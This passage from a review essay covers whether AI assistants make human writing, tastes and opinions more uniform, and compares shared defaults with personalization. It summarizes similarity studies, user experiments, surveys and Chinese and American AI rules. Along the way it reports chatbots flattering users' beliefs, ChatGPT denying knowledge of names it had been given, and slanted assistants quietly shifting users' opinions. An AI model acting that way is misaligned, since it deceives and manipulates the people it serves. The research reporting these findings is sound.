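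The new baseline might also be too strict. It consists entirely of models' answers, so if all models write similarly, that shared style raises the baseline too. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that determining how much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt would require a matched set of human answers.

Another of the original measurements has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if every model wrote in a completely distinctive way, and about 22 if a model's identity made no difference. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 human writers.

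### One river and many small streams

Schaeffer and colleagues contradicted the claim about two clusters. They asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original team's data, a river appeared in 90.2 percent of answers. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent and was not the second most common idea. The original plot reduced the vectors to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues did the same with their own answers, the two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

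Time was also a convenient topic for showing that answers are alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven others, including love, food and the Internet, and the answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve.

This correction does little to reduce the concern about sameness, because much of the variety came from five models that tended to give several metaphors in one answer. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used the river.

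This may not be a fault in the models. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot survey to find out, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI and didn't use them.

### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took human answers from OpenAssistant, an open project for which volunteers around the world had answered chatbot prompts. In this collection, 390 prompts, in 13 languages, had about three human answers each. The researchers gave the same prompts to 23 models whose weights are public, 50 times per prompt.

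They used the same embedding model as the other two teams, so the scores are roughly comparable. However, the prompts differ, and some of the figures below are medians rather than means. The first and third rows come from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the others from Davey and colleagues.

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | 0.11 |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.66 |
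| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.75 |
| Same prompt, one model answering twice | 0.86 |

The fairest comparison is between how alike two people's answers are and how alike two different models' answers are. The models' answers are more alike, though by much less than the original study's baseline implied. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than pairs of people. The other eight all involved very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

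For someone choosing an assistant, the difference between using one model and using two is just as important. By this measure, the variety from asking two models is about halfway between that from asking one model twice and that from asking two people. A market with several independent models therefore offers some variety, but several personas on one model may offer less, as Karge's account of partly dependent voters would suggest.

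Davey and colleagues checked their result for single models with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared four-character strings. By every measure, the models' answers were more alike than the volunteers' in all 13 languages. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but cutting answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in similarity.

The comparison between different models is less reliable, because the researchers used only one embedding model and did not correct for length. Basque was an exception, with people's answers more alike than the models'. The human sample was also small, with only three volunteers per prompt.

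The models also tended to repeat themselves more in languages they handled better, as measured by how well they translated into those languages. This is a correlation, and better training may not cause the loss of variety. If it does, default answers will become more uniform for speakers of smaller languages as the models become more useful to them.

People's answers aren't always more varied than those of models. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the words that people and models produced in three short tasks. People used the most evenly varied vocabulary in the two sentence-completion tasks, but Gemini 2.5 surpassed them in word association when set to produce more random output. On a second measure, based on how often the same words recur, people were average in all three tasks.

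### What prompting can change

Jiang and colleagues concluded that model developers would have to restore variety through training, because min-p sampling had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether other remedies would work, especially since their earlier reanalysis of the min-p inventors' data had found no benefit to variety.

They then tried five alternative prompts that asked for something more original, and all five raised the measured diversity of the answers in most comparisons. The strongest was "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." With it, the number of directions in which the pooled answers spread rose from about 44 to 120. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

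However, the share of answers that couldn't be classified rose from 20 percent to around 40 percent, and the effective number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically reliable amount. Some of the new variety may therefore be strange wording rather than new ideas. The researchers also didn't test whether the answers were any good.

To make answers more varied, a reworded instruction has to ask for something different. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models named well-known members of various professions. Changing "a" computer scientist to "any" computer scientist, for example, barely changed the average number of distinct valid names, which went from 33.2 to 32.7.

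These results give pluralists a modest argument for customization. A user can add the poet instruction to her custom settings and get less predictable metaphors from then on. But a company can also add it to the default instructions, which would give everyone more variety without anyone choosing an outlook. The experiment supports changing the instructions but doesn't show whether users or companies should change them.

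The choice of remedy is still open, and Jiang and colleagues plan to test other sampling methods as well as training that rewards variety. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the published evidence fails to establish that the hivemind is real, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

### Values and political leanings

It matters less that AI systems use the same river metaphors than that they give the same advice on how to treat one's parents, and the hivemind data contain little advice of that kind. Creative writing accounted for 58 percent of the requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, personal advice for 4.1 percent, controversial questions for 2.5 percent and questions about values for 2.3 percent. Some requests fell into several categories.

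Earlier studies cited by Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on human feedback reduced the variety of a model's answers, and that models over-represented some groups' opinions. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced the models they tested.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a more recent study on a topic closer to values, compares people's and models' norms for expressing emotions such as friendly feelings. The models answered in the persona of someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. The study measures the variety of answers as an effective number of categories, where a value of three means roughly as much variety as three equally common answers. For the United States, the models averaged 2.79 and people averaged 4.94.

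That difference alone isn't a defect in an adviser. Users wouldn't want an assistant to recommend forgiveness one day and revenge the next because the public is divided. The correlations matter more. The models' answers correlated with one another at 0.72 on average, but with people's at only 0.47. Different companies' models had similar norms, which were not especially close to those of the people the models were supposed to represent.

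The persona results also suggest a risk in customization. The models' answers varied slightly more when they answered as Mexicans, averaging 3.3 categories, but actual Mexicans averaged 5.26. Sorensen and colleagues had worried that a broad label could reduce people to a stereotype, and these figures seem to show that happening. A Catholic who sets her assistant to answer as a Catholic may get a narrower range of Catholic views than she would hear from other parishioners. A parish that trains a model on its own members' judgments might do better, though this study doesn't test that.

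On party politics, the evidence is more about a shared lean than a lack of variety. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. A correct answer can favor one party, so perceived slant isn't necessarily error. But if most models lean the same way, a conservative won't escape the lean by switching brands, and pluralists can fairly call that a common default.

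Companies have started to test for bias themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests for the same help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy. A model passes when it helps both sides equally well. Most of the leading models tested passed on roughly 90 percent of pairs or more, while Meta's Llama 4 passed on 66 percent. Anthropic wrote the test and graded it with its own model, which is a reason for caution even though a Google model scored highest.

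A model can pass this test and still lean left when nobody specifies a side, so the two results don't conflict. Both studies used openly political requests, so neither can detect a moral outlook in advice about a strict parent or an unpaid family debt, where pluralists think much of a default's influence lies.

Training may also narrow answers on matters of taste and judgment. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The scores matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer or liked several answers about equally. A grader that scores one of several equally popular answers higher than the rest could teach a model to give everyone that answer. Jiang and colleagues have not shown that this caused the sameness they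 measured.

### From answers to users

In the three similarity studies, researchers sent the same prompts to models without any user's memory or custom instructions. That is the right way to test a default, but it doesn't measure the answers that more than a billion people read. Two parents asking about discipline will rarely describe the same child. One may have a fourteen-year-old who lies about homework and the other a seventeen-year-old who drinks, and good answers to them should differ even if the assistant has a single view of parenting. The paraphrase test changed only the wording of a request, not the situation.

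A similarity score for AI answers also doesn't measure how people use those answers. A man writing a eulogy may read that time is a river, find it trite, and think of his mother's kitchen clock instead. Another may copy the line unchanged. The same output then makes eulogies more varied in the first case and less varied in the second.

It also cannot show what people would have read without an assistant. The assistant changed nothing if the man would otherwise have taken the river from a website of funeral readings, but if he would have asked his sister, it may have replaced a memory that only she had.

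Varied outputs also don't guarantee that any one user sees variety. A model that used the river metaphor half the time and the thief metaphor the other half would look more diverse in all of these tests, but a user who asked once would see only one metaphor and wouldn't know the model had another.

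## Experiments on people who use shared or personalized AI

Similar AI answers make people more alike only if people use those answers. To test whether this happens, researchers give some participants an assistant and others none, or give participants different kinds of assistant, and compare what they write, choose or believe. Pluralists who fear uniform defaults need experiments to support the claims that a shared assistant makes its users more alike and that personalized or varied assistants prevent this.

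### Stories written from AI ideas

The best-known experiment on the first claim is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), who compared short stories by 293 people. One group wrote without AI, another could request one plot idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, give the increase in similarity as 10.7 percent with one idea and 8.9 percent with five. The effect was smaller than those percentages suggest. On a scale where identical texts score 100, a story's similarity to its group's average rose from 90.0 without AI to 90.8 with one idea and 90.7 with five.

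Everyone who got AI ideas in that experiment got them from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman suspected that this uniform prompt had caused the convergence, rather than AI as such. They had a language model play ten personas, each with a background, a way of thinking and a taste in books, and write 30 plots as each one. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, plots by the same persona 87.4, and plots from the original plain prompt 91.0. The comparison with the plain prompt is uneven because the personas ran on a newer model and wrote their plots in lists, where a model can avoid repeating itself, while each plain-prompt plot came from a separate run.

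Wan and Kalman then analyzed stories by 97 people in Britain, who had written with no AI idea, one idea, or up to five ideas from the mixed pool. Similarity to the group average was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one idea and 90.2 with up to five, and the differences could easily be due to chance. When they compared the stories in pairs, those written with one idea were reliably less alike than the unaided ones, but a more conservative analysis did not confirm this. So the varied ideas probably didn't make the stories more alike, but they may not have made them more varied either. The sample was small, but its margin of error still excludes an increase in similarity as large as the one Doshi and Hauser measured with one idea. Wan and Kalman did not give uniform ideas to any group, so their main conclusion depends on comparing two experiments with different writers and models.

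The writers didn't choose their personas. A company could copy this design by rotating personas behind its default, without offering customization. If users chose for themselves, many might choose the same popular persona, and some personas would add little variety. The most distinctive plots came from "Carlos from the Caribbean," who likes comedy, and the least distinctive from "Elena from North America," who is entrepreneurial and likes graphic novels. Wan and Kalman guess that Elena's plots are close to what the model would have written without a persona.

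Personalization had less effect in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), where people designed creative campaigns. The campaigns averaged 53.7 for creativity with a generic AI, 52.3 with a personalized one and 56.5 with a partly personalized one, differences within the margin of error. Campaigns that the AI produced alone averaged 31.8 and had much more uniform content. Among the third of campaigns with the highest quality, personalization was associated with an increase of about 20 points in creativity. But personalization could have affected quality before the researchers sorted the campaigns by it, so this result is weak evidence that personalization caused the increase.

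### Two assistants instead of one

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, spending about five minutes on each. Some worked alone, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both, with a different job for each assistant. On the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. A language model then extracted the main points of every essay, and the researchers measured how similar those points were across essays on the same prompt.

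The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3 times in 100. The pluralist argument, however, requires similarity to be lower with two assistants than with one, and that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues state the finding more firmly in their abstract, where they say that two assistants preserved greater diversity. They also had to exclude 172 of the 419 people they recruited, and they suspect this was partly because automated programs had signed up.

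The experiment may understate how much a single shared assistant makes people converge, because the researchers counted users of Claude and users of ChatGPT as one group. It also can't separate the effect of having two models from the effect of giving them different roles. Neither assistant had a moral or political outlook.

Essays improved by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two. But people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often and found the help less useful. Someone who wanted to hear from a Catholic and a secular assistant side by side might soon stop using one.

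In the same paper, 315 people practiced mathematics problems and then took a test without help. They answered about 42 percent of the questions correctly after practicing alone, 59 percent after practicing with an AI tutor, and 65 percent after practicing with the tutor and two AI "classmates" who made typical mistakes. The extra gain from the classmates was small enough to be due to chance, though Mill would have expected people to learn from seeing errors corrected.

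### Which parts of writing converge

Variety seems to fall most when AI supplies the ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with AI help at different stages. Variety fell mainly when AI helped think up the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, differences between the writers still made the whole collection more varied. An earlier study of advertising by Chen and Chan (2024), which Wan and Kalman summarize, fits this pattern. The ads became 60 percent more similar when AI wrote them for people, and 32 percent more similar when it only reviewed what people had written.

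These results suggest that the point at which people consult an assistant may matter, as well as its outlook. If Agnes works out a plan for her father's care and then asks for objections, the plan is still hers. But if she starts by asking what people in her position usually do, she may never think of the arrangement that would have suited her family.

AI can also make texts more uniform in one feature and less uniform in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College under three different instructions. GPT-5 then scored 6,875 texts on several scales, including essays that GPT-5-mini wrote alone. No student took part in the revision, so the study does not show how students respond to AI.

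A plain request to improve the essay reduced the variance of scores for cohesion, the quality of the connections between ideas, by 78 percent. The average score of the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and that of the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. Most of this convergence came from improvements to the weaker essays, which pluralists have no reason to object to.

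The change in the variance of argument depth, the number of reasoning steps between evidence and claim, depended on the instruction. Variance fell by 47 percent after the plain request and by 52 percent after an instruction to rewrite the essay in the model's own way, but rose by 89 percent after an instruction to strengthen the argument with counterarguments and rebuttals. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI.

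That conclusion is plausible, but the spread of scores doesn't measure the spread of ideas. Two essays that defend opposite sides of a question in equal depth get the same score. A model could also add the same counterargument to every essay, which would deepen some more than others and so increase the variance in scores without making the ideas more varied.

### When an agent makes the choice

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research on AI and writing, a person remains responsible for the result. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that choose on a person's behalf in *The Basic B*** Effect*. The title refers to a journalist's complaint that her AI advisers wanted to give her thoroughly conventional tastes. The researchers measured distinctiveness and individual variety separately, so they could detect a gain in one alongside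 a loss in the other.

Their first study used about 110,000 decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow pages, such as Lady Gaga's or one about volleyball. An app had collected the data between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 of these pages at random, arranged them in 50 pairs, and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user. A personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line profile based on the user's status updates.

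The user had already chosen both pages in every pair, so neither was the right answer. The researchers compared the agents' choices with a random pick from each pair. An agent with no leaning of its own would, on average, have chosen a set of pages much like the random one. The researchers discarded pairs for which an agent gave no valid answer, which left 42,003. The choices were simulated from records of what people had once liked, so nobody followed a page because an agent had picked it.

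Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness by popularity, counting a set of pages as more distinctive if it had more pages with few followers. In their data, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. This is an imperfect measure of how much people differ from one another, because if every agent chose Piaf, all users would count as distinctive despite having the same taste.

They measured individual variety in two ways. Topical variety is how evenly a person's choices are spread over categories such as music, sports and television. If $p_i$ is the share of choices in category $i$ and there are $k$ categories, the score is

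$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}.$$

Twelve films spread evenly over six genres score 1, twelve split evenly between two of those genres score 0.39, and twelve of the same genre score 0. For psychological variety, the researchers calculated the average personality of each page's followers and measured how much these averages differed across the chosen pages. Someone who follows some pages popular with extraverts and others popular with introverts scores higher than someone who follows only one kind.

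Both agents chose more popular pages than random selection did. Distinctiveness fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and by 0.08 with the personalized one. But the personalized agent reduced topical variety more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. It also reduced psychological variety by 0.09, while the generic agent raised it by 0.12. So personalization kept people more distinct from one another but narrowed each person's own range. All of these effects are small.

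In the second study, the researchers compared agents with people making fresh choices. They had 348 participants browse catalogs of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and choose at least ten items from each, making 12,097 choices in all. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number from each catalog. In the main comparison, the personalized agent used a profile based on the participant's past messages to ChatGPT. Other versions used the items the participant had just chosen and had to add new ones. The researchers also compared agents that picked a whole list at once with agents that picked one item at a time.

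The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the participants' own, in standard deviations. In this study, psychological variety means how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning.

| Agent's information and method | Distinctiveness | Topical variety | Psychological variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, whole list | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ChatGPT history, whole list | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
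| Choices in the same catalog, whole list | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| None, one at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| ChatGPT history, one at a time | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Choices in the same catalog, one at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

In this study the generic agent again chose much more popular items than people did, but the main personalized agent chose less popular items than people did. The first study was therefore the only one in which both agents favored popular items. The trade-off between distinctiveness and variety appeared in both studies, with the main personalized agent making more distinctive but less varied choices than the generic agent.

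The trade-off also depends on how the agent works. The generic agent produced more varied lists than people's own choices only when it picked a whole list at once. When it picked one item at a time, its lists were less varied than the participants' own, and people who delegate in daily life will more often want a single item, such as a film for tonight. The least varied lists came from the agent that knew a participant's earlier choices in the same catalog and added each new pick to that record before making the next. A few thrillers in the record could lead it to pick another, which would make the next pick more likely to be a thriller too.

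With most of the personalized agents, participants with rarer tastes were also no more likely than others to get rare items. In the model by Castro and colleagues, some variety came from an assistant's errors about its users, and some of the variety between these agents' lists may also come from error.

In both studies, the agents worked separately and no participant accepted or rejected their picks, but Columbia Business School, where three of the researchers work, describes the findings as if people had relied on the agents. A real user might reject a fourth thriller and ask for a comedy.

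One part of the second study tested how people respond to AI. Participants saw the catalogs in a random order, an order ChatGPT chose for a general audience, or an order it chose for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, except that people with the personal order chose slightly more popular items than people with the random one. But every participant could see all 150 items, whereas a chat assistant might mention only three.

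These agents were personalized rather than customized, because no participant told an agent how to choose. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an agent explores, which would be customization, but they did not test this. They also studied tastes in entertainment and Facebook pages, and an agent that narrows what someone watches might not narrow her moral views in the same way.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes opinions

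Both a company's default assistant and one customized by a user or community can be slanted, so it matters whether the slant changes what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterward shifted toward the assistant's side.

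*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in two further experiments with a combined 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an autocomplete tool suggested slanted phrases. Their stated attitudes moved toward the tool's position, and most didn't notice its bias. The change was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and warnings about bias before or after the task did not prevent the shift.

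Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which. They then gave opinions on political topics or divided a budget. Both the opinions and the budgets moved toward the chatbot's bias, whichever party the participants supported.

Studies have produced different results on whether warnings reduce an AI's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with a ChatGPT model that tried to change their mind about economic policy. The model was less persuasive to people who had first read that its training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The different results may be compatible. In this experiment, the model argued openly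 and the warning linked it to the opposing party, so people had a reason to resist. Writers who accept a phrase suggested by an AI may feel that the thought is their own, and a general warning about bias gives them little to resist.

Persuasion can also fail or backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that a chatbot that appealed to people's values moved their views on public spending in the opposite direction to the one intended. The study was small and exploratory, and earlier research on correcting false beliefs has mostly failed to find a backfire effect.

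In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's slant and hid it from participants. The results therefore apply most directly to slanted defaults and to personas that a business sets without telling users. A user who sets her own assistant to argue as a socialist knows its outlook, which may put her on guard, but she may also trust it more because it agrees with her.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which 59 percent changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33 percent for one that reinforced their view and 31 percent for a balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The result gives some support to Mill's advice to seek out opponents, although a changed opinion isn't necessarily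 a better one.

Counting changed opinions may miss other effects of an assistant that agrees with its user, such as making her more certain. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with different personas, cites evidence that sycophantic chatbots approve of users' beliefs almost 50 percent more often than human judges do, and that users trust them more. It also cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they think chatbots have less of an agenda. Chatbots might therefore be a good way to hear opposing views, if users asked for them.

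Some people may not recognize a bot's slant even when a researcher has built it in. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants checked facts with a left-leaning or right-leaning bot, which they chose themselves in the second of two studies. On average, they rated a bot with opposing politics as further from their own views than a bot that shared their politics. But in a random pair of ratings, one of each kind, the opposing bot would be rated further away only about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

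Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could move a whole population's position on a policy. Suppose half of a country averages 2 on a five-point scale, the other half averages 4, and an assistant moves its users by half a point. If everyone uses the same slanted assistant, the national average moves from 3 to 3.5, and the two halves remain 2 points apart. If each half uses an assistant that leans its own way, the average stays at 3, but the gap grows to 3 points. Divergence would then prevent one company from shifting the national average, but it would also increase polarization. This calculation assumes that a like-minded assistant moves people as far as an opposing one does, which none of these experiments establishes.

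### From one session to a way of life

Most of these experiments lasted one sitting, and many measured opinions a few minutes after the AI had influenced them. A participant who moves half a point on the death penalty may move back the next day after talking to her husband, or she may move further each time she uses the assistant over the following years. A short experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes or test McCord's prediction that years of deferring to AI would weaken people's judgment.

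Evidence over longer periods comes mostly from observing what people write. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) report that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have become less varied as the use of language models has spread. They think the models are already changing how people write. But researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI in these settings, so other changes could have contributed. People who write in similar styles may also still live very differently.

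Even a long experiment on separate individuals would miss much of what critics of divergence fear. A shared norm exists only if people expect one another to follow it and accept certain reasons when someone breaks it. The participants in these studies mostly worked alone with an AI and never had to settle anything with one another. To test the fear directly, researchers could assign whole neighborhoods or clubs to shared or customized assistants for a year, then have the members decide something together, such as how to spend a common budget. They could record whether members still gave reasons the others recognized and whether the losers accepted the result.

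## Surveys and cases from systems in use

In the experiments, people used assistants that researchers had set up. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini at home have their own past conversations with it, and a company or government can change what it tells them. Surveys and records of real systems are less controlled than experiments, but they show what those users want and who makes decisions for them.

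### What users want and what their chatbots return

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants each considered 20 of 60 everyday questions and said whether a chatbot should adapt its answers to what it already knew or had inferred about them. The survey excluded anything a user asks for in the prompt, so it measured demand for personalization rather than customization.

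Demand for personalization depended on the question. Two-thirds wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21 percent wanted one about faulty code. Participants wanted personalization for 57 percent of travel questions, 49 percent of relationship questions, 41 percent of health questions and 31 percent of legal questions. The survey's categories did not include politics or religion, so it can't show how many people want an assistant that shares their party or faith. The closest category is probably relationship advice, on which participants split almost evenly.

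Participants also wrote their own instructions about what a chatbot should personalize. The most common request, from 22 percent, was not to personalize work topics. Many instructions were too vague to follow. One asked for personalization "where a unique response is required." This is a practical problem because customization works best for people who can say what they want.

Wang and colleagues then recruited 800 people to paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalization switched on, and send back the answers. Seven of the questions each asked for five recommendations on a subject from the survey. The researchers measured personalization as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots personalized more than people wanted on most subjects, and less than they wanted on cuisines and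 dating apps.

High scores on this measure are hard to interpret, because an assistant that recommended films at random would score well without knowing anything about its user. The comparison with the survey is also loose, since the survey measures the share of people who want tailored answers and this measure is the share of recommendations that are unusual.

The low scores are more informative. Of 387 ChatGPT users who got an answer about cuisines, 378 were told to try both Italian and Mexican food, while three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. The answers were nearly uniform even though these were real accounts with personalization switched on. This is some of the most direct evidence of the sameness pluralists fear, although it only concerns food recommendations.

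The personalization that did occur often didn't suit the user. ChatGPT recommended a dating app for queer people to only 14 of the 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, which mainly queer men use, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men.

Stating an identity outright had a much stronger effect. When the researchers sent GPT-4o Mini simulated requests with an instruction to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended *Black Panther* every time. In the field study, only one of 400 ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that film. This is the stereotyping that Sorensen and colleagues warned of. A user who customizes her assistant by naming a group she belongs to may still get a uniform answer, the one given to everyone who names that group.

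Many people didn't know what was shaping the answers they got. Sixty-eight percent of the ChatGPT users were unaware of its memory feature, as were 55 percent of those who had something stored in it. Asking the assistant was an unreliable way to find out. When users had put their names in their custom instructions, ChatGPT denied knowing their names 39 percent of the time.

After seeing their stored memories, 91 percent of participants said they would keep using the feature, but by the end of the study only 26 percent wanted to leave personalization on. The researchers had told everyone to enable it, so some may have been returning to their usual settings. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people have chosen the personalization they get.

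### How different groups judge the same answer

A company that trains a default model on human ratings has to combine the judgments of people who disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time.

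Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, while political views and ethnicity made no reliable difference to toxicity ratings. Conservatives rated the answers about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, in which effects usually describe odds. If these do, the gap between men and women is smaller than it sounds, because about 45 percent of comparable men would call an answer toxic if half of women did.

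Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on feedback from different groups. On average, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity on the same scale, compared with a model without this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
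|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

An averaged default does fairly well here. Averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, and its advantage over majority voting was twice the difference between using women's and men's ratings. An average moves toward a minority's judgment, which a majority vote discards. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly partly because it left too little data, since raters agreed completely on only about one answer in seven.

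Ali and colleagues, however, measured success by toxicity scores from a single model, GPT-4o Mini, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Averaging can reduce toxicity by that measure and still leave a model too cautious for some users and too harsh for others.

Separate defaults for men and women would not solve this problem. The researchers measured agreement within each group on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Women and men each scored 0.38, and liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants each scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A default built for women would therefore not suit many women, which is a reason to let individuals choose their own settings instead of assigning them by group.

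The answers came from a model without safety training, so they were probably more offensive than those of a commercial assistant. People might disagree less about milder answers, or disagree about different things.

### China's rule on socialist values

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Anyone who provides or uses a public generative AI service must uphold "core socialist values," an official list of twelve that includes prosperity and friendliness. The measures also prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

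A technical standard published in 2024 made these duties more specific. Companies had to test their assistants on at least 500 questions that called for a refusal, and the assistants had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. Companies also needed at least 500 questions that called for an answer, on topics that included China's political system. The assistants could refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so they couldn't avoid taking a position by declining to discuss politics.

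Users who think an assistant has broken the rules can complain to the company or report it to the authorities, but this does little for users who object to the rules themselves. Custom instructions don't solve this either, because the duty to uphold the official values applies to people who use an assistant as well as companies that provide one. Switching brands doesn't help, since Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all under the same requirement.

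The law has a gap for models that nobody offers to the public, so a person with enough computing power can download an open model and retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. But a Chinese company could not lawfully offer such a model to the Chinese public, and few people can retrain one themselves.

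Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that uniformity is the greater threat. The Chinese measures impose the same political limits on every public assistant through the kind of state power that Rawls warned of. They also show that having many companies doesn't guarantee a variety of outlooks.

The Chinese rule is so dangerous, though, because it closes off the alternatives. A company's default in a free country may be slanted, but its users can change it, criticize it in public or use a competitor's product. The Chinese case is therefore a good argument against laws that impose an outlook, but a much weaker argument that a default people are free to reject does more harm than divergence would.

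### Neutrality in American government purchases

President Donald Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market.

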